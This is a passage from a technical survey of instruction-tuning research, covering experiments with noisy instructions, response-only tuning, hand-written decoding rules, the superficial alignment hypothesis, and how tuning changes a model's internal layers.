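### Scrambled instructions and newer models

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tried milder damage on newer models. They combined Dolly, a part of Super-NaturalInstructions and a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, and damaged the instructions in six ways: deleting common function words, deleting a quarter of all words, shuffling a quarter of the words, replacing some words, inserting extra words or adding misspellings. They did not change the text that the instruction applies to. They tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models with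 7 to 72 billion parameters.

Damaging every training instruction did almost no harm to Llama-3.1-70B's scores. The model scored 78.6 on the MMLU exam after training on damaged instructions and 78.1 after training on clean ones. The scores were 81.7 and 81.8 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 82.0 and 82.3 on school mathematics. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B did at least as well on reasoning and mathematics after training on Alpaca data with the words of each instruction shuffled as it did after training on the intact instructions.

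Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise discourages the model from depending on particular wordings. The benchmarks provide little evidence for this, because the untuned models already did about as well, which leaves little benefit from tuning for noise to reduce. On the reasoning tasks, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.8, and tuning it on clean Alpaca data lowered this to 60.9. TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are both true and informative, is a better check because tuning did help. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.5% to 60.2% with clean instructions and to 61.3% with fully shuffled ones.

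Removing all the information in an instruction requires removing the instruction itself, because shuffled words can still reveal the task. For example, "French sentence the into translate" leaves little doubt about what to do. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, T5-XL kept a little under half of the benefit of a task definition when the definition's words were in random order.

### Training on responses alone

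Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions in the response-tuning experiment described earlier, and Llama-2-7B did nearly as well as a normally tuned copy. The early OLMo model did similarly, winning 43.7% of comparisons, while its base model won 4.7%. Hewitt and colleagues call this implicit instruction tuning, meaning training that produces instruction following without being designed to.

One possible explanation is that many responses repeat the question. A response that begins "Here are some common concerns about planting trees" contains a kind of instruction, and the model could learn to continue from it. GPT-4 classified about a tenth of the responses in the training set, LIMA, as beginning this way. Hewitt and colleagues had these rewritten, and response tuning still won 43.3% of the time with OLMo.

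A more direct test looks at what the base model could do beforehand. Take two instruction-response pairs, (x, y) and (x′, y′). The model ranks the responses correctly if

$$p(y \mid x) > p(y' \mid x)$$

so that the right response to x is more probable than a good response to something else. Hewitt and colleagues found that the untuned Llama-2-7B did this for 80.4% of pairs from Alpaca's data and the tuned one for 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Chance would be 50%. The comparison probably understates the ability, because the probability of a whole response falls with its length, so a short irrelevant answer can beat a long correct one. Base models fail to answer because they give still more probability to text that is no answer at all, such as another question. Raising the probability of responses in general is then enough to bring the right one to the top.

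*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) compared response tuning with ordinary instruction tuning more broadly. It used four base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and the responses from Alpaca (rewritten by GPT-4), Dolly and LIMA. Three students rated the answers to 805 requests. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that they found unacceptable.

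| Training data | Instructions and responses | Responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1% | 2% |
| Dolly | 3% | 13% |
| LIMA | 7% | 13% |

The figure for the untuned model was 94%. Acceptability is a lenient measure, though, and the students accepted some answers that missed minor requirements. InFoBench is a stricter test that breaks each of 500 instructions into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of the requirements before tuning, 69% after training on Alpaca's responses alone and 77% after training on the full instruction-response pairs. Across the four models, the gain from response tuning was 80% to 90% of the gain from instruction tuning.

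Response tuning falls short on the details of an instruction. One instruction asked for five exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by at least two keywords in brackets, with the keywords separated by a semicolon. The model trained on instruction-response pairs did this. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

An and colleagues then added refusals of dangerous requests to the training responses. The ordinary models were also trained on the requests themselves, while the response-tuned models had to recognise dangerous requests without any examples in fine-tuning, although many of the refusals named what was wrong, such as violence towards animals. With 500 refusals added to 1,000 other responses, the response-tuned Gemma-2-9B trained on Alpaca refused 88% of dangerous requests, close to the 92% for the model trained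 on request-response pairs. This was one of the best results. The response-tuned Mistral-7B trained on Dolly refused 39%, against 87% with pairs. Averaged over all twelve combinations of model and dataset, adding the refusals raised the refusal rate from 25% to 85% for models trained on pairs and from 29% to 60% for response-tuned models.

The gap is much wider here than in the ratings of everyday answers. Refusals and helpful answers are both common in the training data, and only the request determines which is appropriate, so training on responses alone can teach the model to refuse but gives it little help in deciding when to do so.

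Training on text that doesn't answer an instruction can also improve a model's answers. An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 excerpts from news articles, and GPT-4 rated the model's answers to ordinary requests 3.24 out of 5 on average. The untuned model averaged 2.12, and the same model tuned on responses from the three datasets averaged 3.39 to 4.00. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, used the first half of a random web text in place of the instruction and had GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo write the rest. Base models trained on these texts also began to follow instructions. In both experiments, however, a tuned model had written or polished the training text. GPT-4o, for example, had given the news excerpts a friendly, conversational tone. The data were therefore closer to a chatbot's answers than their subjects suggest.

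### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still trains the model on a wide range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues removed this variety too, by training on instruction-response pairs for a single task. The table gives these models' win rates against a copy trained on LIMA, on the same varied requests as before.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
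| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems answered in prose when asked how the US states got their names. The model trained on recipes answered the same question with a list marked by hyphens, like the ingredient lists in its training data. The model trained on mathematics answered most requests normally but tended to end with four hash signs and a whole number, the dataset's marker for a final answer. It used the dataset's full style only when the request resembled a mathematics problem.

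The model trained on chess answered the question about the states with a chess game, as it did almost every request. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this happens because chess games begin in so few ways that the model becomes nearly certain of the first tokens. In terms of the two parts of the loss described earlier, training made chess games so likely in general that the instruction could no longer outweigh that tendency. The instructions in the chess data give the two players' ratings, which predict very little about the moves, but this weak link between instruction and response is probably not the cause, because response tuning provides no link at all and still works.

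### Three hand-written rules

Since such different training data have similar effects, Hewitt and colleagues suspected that the necessary change to the base model is simple. To test this, they wrote the change by hand and trained nothing. For each possible next token w after the text x, they multiplied the base model's probability by one from a small set of rules:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

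Z(x) rescales the products so they sum to one. The rules give each token a score r, and p_rules is proportional to e^r. A score of 0 therefore leaves a token's weight unchanged, while a score of 3 multiplies it by about 20.

| Rule | Score | Effect before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the end marker more as the response grows | 15 × length / 250 | × 20 after 50 tokens |
| Change the probabilities of 15 chosen tokens | −6 to +1 | "should" ÷ 400, "I" ÷ 150, "!" × 2.7 |
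| Discourage tokens already in the response | −1.5 | ÷ 4.5 |

The second rule lowers the probability of "I" and "should" because the base model often began mistaken refusals with them. It also lowers the probability of the chat template's angle brackets, which the model tended to repeat, and slightly raises the probability of symbols for headings and lists.

Suppose that after 50 tokens the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.60, "The" 0.35 and the end marker 0.05, and that neither word has appeared yet. Multiplying by the rules' factors gives about 0.004, 0.35 and 1.00. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.003, 0.26 and 0.74, so the response will probably end here.

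With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, about as many as after training on mathematics or poems. Removing the rule for the end marker lowered this to 10.4%, removing the penalty for repetition to 14.3%, and removing the changes to the 15 tokens to 16.3%. Hewitt and colleagues print three answers and consider only one of them, an explanation of kickball, really good. But none of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, so the connection between the question about kickball and its answer comes from the base model.

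### Shortcuts or existing ability

Kung and Peng suspect that tuning mostly teaches shortcuts, such as the answer format, which raise scores without the model really using the instruction. Hewitt et al. and An et al. think that the base model could already map instructions to answers, and that tuning reveals this ability. On both interpretations of these experiments, training mainly changes which kind of text the model produces, but they differ on whether the resulting model follows instructions.

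For T5-Large with little training data, shortcuts are the better explanation, since random guessing matches its score. Shortcuts can't explain how a model trained on poems can write a recipe, or why the rule-based model stays on the subject. A model that had learned only the form of an answer would write well-formed answers that didn't address the question. T0's score rose from 34% to 51% once it had to choose a permitted label, which also suggests that a bad format had hidden an ability it already had.

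Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and tests. Kung and Peng mainly studied a model with under a billion parameters on classification and other research tasks, some of them very artificial. The response-tuning studies used much larger models and everyday requests, such as questions about passwords or Japanese street food. The web is full of questions followed by answers, so pretraining unsurprisingly teaches a model to answer requests like these. The results are weaker evidence that pretraining also enables a model to handle instructions unlike anything on the web.

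The existing-ability reading is also incomplete. Leaving instructions out of the fine-tuning data lowered Llama-3.1-8B's InFoBench score by eight points and made its refusals much less reliable, which wouldn't happen if tuning only revealed a complete mapping the model already had. Matched pairs seem to teach the model to follow an instruction's requirements more exactly and to choose between kinds of response. Kung and Peng note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, a possibility they did not study.

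### The Task-Specificity Score

How much a model can learn from matched pairs depends on whether the responses in them need their instructions. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, measure this for each pair. For an instruction I, an input X and a response Y, a model first writes K other instructions that someone might plausibly give for the same input, without seeing the response. The score is

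$$\text{TSS} = \log \frac{p(Y \mid I, X)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(Y \mid I_k, X)}$$

The numerator is the response's probability given its own instruction, and the denominator is its average probability given the alternative instructions. The score resembles the instruction-dependent part of the training loss, except that the input stays fixed.

In an invented example, the input is "The bakery was closed all day on Sunday." A French translation might have a probability of 0.2 under the instruction to translate the sentence into French and an average of 0.00002 under four other instructions, for a score of 9.2. The response "The bakery was shut on Sunday" follows an instruction to summarise the sentence, but it would also suit a request to paraphrase or simplify. Its probability might be 0.010 under its own instruction and average 0.006 under the others, for a score of only 0.5. Training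 on this summary example teaches the model very little about what distinguishes a summary.

An older filter compares the probability of the response with and without the instruction. The summary might score well on that measure, because almost any sensible instruction makes it more likely than no instruction does. The new score is less reliable when the alternative instructions are implausible, because nearly every response then looks specific to its instruction. A variant called TSS++ therefore uses the alternatives hardest to tell from the real instruction, and adds a bonus for responses to which the model assigns high probability.

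Kadasi and colleagues used the scores to select training data from Alpaca, Dolly and Natural Instructions for three base models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters. When they kept 5% of the data, some version of the score gave the best result in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Chance alone would produce about five such wins, because four of the seven methods they compared were versions of the score. The best method beat random selection by an average of 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmarks, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. TSS++ accounted for six of the eight wins, and its bonus for likely responses is unrelated to the instruction.

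The largest gain was on Llama-3.2-1B with 45% of Alpaca, where TSS++ reached a total of 147.3, compared with 141.2 for a random 45% and 139.4 for the whole dataset. Scores improved on all four benchmarks, but these test knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. Kadasi and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the high-scoring pairs follows instructions more closely, which is where the TSS++ score should matter most.

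## Measurements of how much instruction tuning adds to the model

Hewitt and colleagues found that three hand-written rules can get a base model to answer requests, so instruction tuning may add little that the model lacks. The superficial alignment hypothesis generalizes this idea. "Alignment" here means making a base model behave like an assistant, through either instruction tuning or preference training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base model.

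That inference is not strictly valid, because a model could have an ability from pretraining and still need many examples before it uses that ability reliably. Much of the later argument depends on this difference between having an ability and using it reliably.

### LIMA's thousand examples

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 pairs, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied requests but uniform answers in the style of a helpful assistant, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short or written in the first person.

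Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer equally good or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude (April 2023) | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |

These figures include ties, and GPT-4's answers won outright 57% of the time. LIMA was trained on only 1,000 examples, but it also beat a copy of LLaMA 65B trained on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs.

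Experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggested that the number of tuning examples matters little. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's grades of the answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale. Thirty extra examples could make a big difference if they were of a new kind. LIMA's training data had no multi-turn conversations, and in ten test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the data, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are probably too few to teach a model what a conversation is, so it had probably learned that before instruction tuning.

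The weakness of this evidence is that nearly all the tests asked people or ChatGPT to judge answers to everyday requests, and such judgments favor the style that LIMA's data was selected to teach. Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA on 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, and it met the requirements of 16. But one of these prompts asked for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin, which is new only relative to LIMA's 1,000 training examples.

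### Token choices before and after tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning affects each token of an answer. A tuned model answered a request, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's answer so far, and recorded how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token.

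Llama-2-7B-chat answered 1,000 requests, and at 77.7% of positions its token was also the base model's first choice. At 92.2% of positions, it was among the base model's top three. The remaining tokens were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry". When the answer to a question was "Chihuahua", the base model also predicted that word. Results were similar for two other pairs of base and tuned models in which the tuned model had only supervised training. The base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

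Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the hypothesis, but the percentages overstate the support, and the kinds of tokens that changed are better evidence than how many changed. The base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written, so it never had to produce the earlier part of the response itself. Many tokens are also easy for any competent model to predict, such as the end of a long word. And a single token can change the whole result, as when "cannot" turns an answer into a refusal or one wrong digit ruins a calculation.

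### A prompt in place of tuning

If tuning mostly changes how answers begin and what they look like, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, with a list of rules and three fixed questions and answers. Each example answer opens by engaging with the question, lists points where that suits, and closes with a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety.

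| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Lin and colleagues add that mathematics, coding and interactive agent tasks may still require tuning. Tuning can also do harm. Mistral's tuned version gave the wrong answer that Facebook had not changed its corporate name, while the base model prompted with URIAL gave the new name. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* examines such harm.

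The URIAL prompt did less well when *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more base models using MT-Bench. On the first turn, URIAL beat the official tuned version of only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. With Llama-3-70B it scored 7.71 on the first turn and 5.09 on the second, against 8.96 and 8.51 for the tuned version. The official versions had often received preference training too, so the gap does not measure instruction tuning alone.

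Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, much as one of Hewitt and colleagues' rules does. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues also damaged the three examples, with results that closely resemble those of response tuning. These are first-turn scores:

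| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer paired with the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Leaving out the questions barely lowered the scores, but pairing them with the wrong answers lowered them sharply. With six examples, Llama scored 2.13 with wrong pairs and 7.81 with correct ones. So the models picked up how an answer related to its question as well as the style of the answers, and they gave worse answers when the examples showed no sensible relation.

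When Zhao and colleagues used the same good examples for prompting and for fine-tuning, the two methods performed about equally well on the first turn. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, where prompting did worse than the plain base model, probably because the examples had only one turn. Adding a second turn to URIAL's examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. For single requests and small datasets, then, a prompt can do most of what fine-tuning does, but results stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt.

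### Scores that keep rising

Critics of the hypothesis changed the tests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, multi-step questions or instruction following, and scored them on benchmarks with checkable answers. The score P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

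$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

With b = 4, for example, ten times as much data multiplies the score by about 1.8, so a model at 20% would rise to 36%. The law must eventually break down because scores cannot exceed 100%, but the models had not levelled off at a few hundred examples. Scores followed the law more closely on the reasoning tasks than on instruction following.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to sort Llama-3 models' wrong answers by type of error. On mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors mostly disappeared within the first 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

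They also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with copies trained on 1,000 examples of the task itself.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | GPT-4o preferred LIMA model | GPT-4o preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. This is a serious problem for evidence based on preferences, including much of LIMA's, although LIMA's human raters mostly judged requests with no single right answer. The 32-point accuracy gap is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from learning to lay out a solution rather than learning mathematics. The task data showed the model how to break a problem into smaller questions and where to put the final number.

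Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), objects on broader grounds. He agrees that base models have much unused ability and compares them to the chassis of a racing car, which a good team can make much faster over a season. The small open model OLMoE improved from 35 to 48 on an average of benchmarks between two releases, mainly because its developers changed the post-training (everything done after pretraining). But he thinks LIMA's result holds for a narrow set of chat evaluations and that readers draw the wrong lesson from it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to reason at length and do better on a range of tests, and he does not consider that superficial.

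Lambert expects the view that post-training only draws out existing ability to become less accurate as developers spend more on post-training. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, reinforcement learning took about 5% as much computing time as pretraining, and the share has been growing. But his strongest examples come from reinforcement learning, so they count against the view as a claim about all post-training but are little evidence about the supervised stage.

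### Program length as a measure

Part of the disagreement is over words, since nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. A task T consists of a range of inputs, with some more likely than others, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches δ on average. The conditional complexity is the same thing for a program P that may also use the weights θ of a given model:

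$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary English. It might be very short if it could call a language model. The hypothesis is then that a short program is enough to get a high score from a pretrained model on many complex tasks of practical interest.

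No method can compute the shortest program length in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs and measure their lengths. Before answering the test questions, each program either adds a prompt, fine-tunes the model on stored examples, or adds stored LoRA weights. Its length is the size of the Python script plus the size of the stored material. The base model, its tokenizer and all Python libraries don't count toward the length.

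Text that the model predicts well takes few bits to store. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, lets the program store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one eighth takes three. LoRA weights take 16 bits each in the simplest version. The table uses the paper's script sizes, but the other numbers are invented. It assumes that each solved problem has 200 tokens, at an average of one bit per token.

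| What the program does | Script (bits) | Stored material (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts two solved problems in the prompt | 3,704 | 400 | 513 bytes |
| Fine-tunes on 1,000 solved problems | 2,832 | 200,000 | 25 kilobytes |
| Adds one million LoRA weights | 8,376 | 16,000,000 | 2 megabytes |
| Replaces all weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | 2,080 | 112,000,000,000 | 14 gigabytes |

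The measurement also doesn't count the work of finding the program. Even if a developer needed 100,000 examples to train the LoRA weights, the program contains only the weights.

This makes earlier arguments for the hypothesis comparable, because LIMA's few examples, LoRA's few weights and URIAL's prompt are all ways of writing a short program. It also shows that some popular measures are poor. For example, other researchers had compressed the difference between a base model and its tuned version to about one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, that would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the largest compressed dataset in the experiments.

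### Results for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, using checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. Adapting Olmo 3 32B with a program of about 545 bytes raised its score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For Olmo 3 7B, a 499-byte program raised the translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

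Prompts gave the best results among the very shortest programs, fine-tuning on stored examples did best at medium lengths, and LoRA did best among the longest. Reaching a pretrained model's highest score often took much more than a few kilobytes:

| Pretrained model and test | Highest score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
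| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

The last figure is about the size of SmolLM3's complete set of weights, so the program in effect stored a whole new model. This estimate is probably far too high, because the mathematics training data compresses to around 4 megabytes, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training run should end up with the same weights.

Pretraining was clearly necessary. When the researchers adapted an Olmo 3 7B with random weights in the same ways, it reached only 1.1% on GSM8K. It reached 26.6% on IFEval, presumably because nonsensical text can still satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas.

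Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on the released, post-trained models. SmolLM3's best score rose to 82.8% on GSM8K, and on IFEval it rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. The program lengths changed far more than the scores. Beyond about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, a longer program made little difference to the performance of either SmolLM3 or Olmo 3 7B. They conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the strong performance that pretraining makes possible.

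Instruction tuning may not explain all of this. The paper notes that the developers included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. The released models had also gone through the later stages of pretraining and, in Olmo 3's case, reinforcement learning.

### What the lengths settle

The results support a modest version of the hypothesis. A prompt of a few hundred bytes contains almost no mathematics, so if it raises a model's accuracy from below 30% to above 70%, the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. A rise in accuracy after fine-tuning, such as the one Raghavendra and colleagues found, may therefore not mean that the model learned new reasoning.

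The critics are right that performance keeps improving with more data on many tasks, and that a thousand examples are often not enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this, which is why their definition includes a target score. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with 151 kilobytes, but they suspect that solving the remaining problems would take considerably more information.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject a stricter test of superficiality. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) calls an improvement superficial if it requires training only the model's output layer. Improvements on reasoning tasks fail this test. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the alternatives, so failing the test shows only that the output layer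 is an inefficient place to make the change.

The definition leaves "superficial" open because it sets no maximum length or minimum score. The 3-megabyte result on IFEval confirms the hypothesis if that counts as small, but not if the standard is a few kilobytes. All the lengths are upper limits, so much shorter programs might exist. Nobody can measure the length without a model, so the amount of information that pretraining supplied remains unknown.

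A program's length also doesn't show whether it changes more than a model's style. A short instruction to answer every question backwards would transform the model's behaviour, while a long program might only adjust its tone. Each program also adapts a model to only one task. The IFEval programs were trained on 37,000 examples built around the same kinds of constraint as the test, with answers by a version of Olmo 3 already trained to meet them. Their size is therefore an estimate of what it takes to meet those constraints, not to follow instructions in general.

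### Changes inside the network

Some researchers have looked for the effects of tuning inside the network. These models pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward part then transforms the result at each position. The numbers passed from layer to layer are called activations.

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models. It used gradients to estimate how much each input word influenced each output word, and interpreted what the attention heads and feed-forward layers respond to. In the tuned models, attention heads captured more of the relationships relevant to the instruction, and the feed-forward layers had rotated towards the kinds of task that users request. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites this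 as a sign that tuning changes the model deeply rather than just teaching it a new format. "Rotated" suggests something in between, in which the model uses its existing knowledge differently.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) measured how much a model's attention to a sentence changed when an instruction was placed in front of it. In LLaMA, the change was mainly in the early layers. In Alpaca and Vicuna, two tuned versions of LLaMA, the change grew stronger in the later layers, which are closer to the output. A prefix of meaningless text had no such effect, so the tuned models were responding to the instruction and not just to extra words.

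Tuning may also change where in the network a model identifies the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identified the 20 attention heads that mattered most for recognising a task from an instruction and the 20 that mattered most for recognising it from worked examples. In Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the two sets shared only seven and four heads respectively. In base models, the heads specific to instructions lay several layers deeper than those specific to examples. After post-training, the two groups lay at almost the same depth, while the heads for examples had hardly changed. This suggests that post-training specifically affects how models process instructions, which would be surprising if it taught only a style of answering.

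Most of the measured change is in the last layers. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that base models and their tuned versions have similar activations in all layers when they read web text, but differ in the later layers when they read instructions from IFEval. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using versions without preference training. In the largest model, the similarity between the base and tuned versions, on a scale with a maximum of 1, stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last.

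A large change is not necessarily useful, though. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained LoRA weights in only one fifth of OLMo 2 7B's layers, just above the middle, the model scored 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for LoRA in every layer. Training only the last fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model's layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. They conclude that effective alignment happens in the middle layers. That conclusion seems premature, since GSM8K tests mathematics, and the best score they report for the 32-billion-parameter model, 32%, is lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's. Swapping blocks of layers between the base and tuned models was a more direct test, but in their example it changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

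The measured size of the change also depends on the method used. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four narrow tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The activations barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity to the originals of at least 0.96 (1 means the same direction). Chopra then analysed them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation using a few of many thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. The similarity between these features fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer. Some of the affected features had no obvious connection to the task, such as features for computer code in a model trained on language inference.

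Chopra's starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows the effect of further fine-tuning. Chopra reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, altered more features in an early layer (30) than in a late one (10). But the method finds the directions in which the activations changed most unusually and lists ten features for each, so these counts represent three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

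## Controlled experiments on when fine-tuning carries over to new instructions

Researchers can rarely be sure that an instruction is new to a pretrained model, so some study small artificial tasks, such as editing a string of letters or pushing boxes around a grid. They know every instruction in the fine-tuning data, so they can change one thing at a time, such as the number of different instructions. A program can also score every answer. However, these tasks have little in common with what people ask a chatbot.

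### Rewriting strings

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to follow rewrite rules. The model reads a rule and a string, and must apply the rule to the first match in the string. *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), a longer version of the study, gives the example iss → art, which changes "mississippi" to "martissippi" and leaves the second "iss" as it is.

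Each rule counts as one instruction. Zhang and colleagues kept the training set at one million examples and varied the number of rules, so a set with 100 rules would have 10,000 examples of each, and one with 100,000 rules would have ten. They tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, no matter how many examples of each training rule they had seen. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a few examples per rule. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the threshold. A plausible explanation is that a model can store what each of 100 rules does, but this gets harder as the number of rules grows, whereas reading the rule from the prompt works for all of them.

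Some rules do not apply to the string they are given. For instance, iss → art should leave "canada" unchanged. When the training data included such cases, models trained on only a few rules returned every string unchanged. They got all these cases right without learning to apply a new rule, and would have scored 50% on a test where half the rules did not apply.

Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were all alike. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on rules with repeated letters, such as aaabbbccc. These models could apply new rules of the same kind but scored zero on less regular ones. Adding rules with repeated groups (abcabc) did not help. Models trained on both kinds and on mirrored groups (abccbaabc) did learn to apply less regular rules, but only if training included more than 500 rules.

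The training strings had to vary too. In one experiment with 1,000 rules, the test strings contained between 1 and 20 matches. A model trained only on strings with a single match got 41% right, while one trained on a mix of strings with 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 matches got 94%.

Two further experiments used pretrained models. Llama-2-7B had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters. When trained on few different instructions, it solved only the cases that required no change, but it improved as the number of different instructions grew. In *Only-IF*, Mistral-7B had to apply algebraic identities, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), inside longer expressions. With the training set fixed at 50,000 examples, training on more identities improved results on new ones.

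### A card game and a navigation task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules the researchers could change. One is a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. In training, the model was told in the prompt that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, it was told that they count as 11, 12 and 13.

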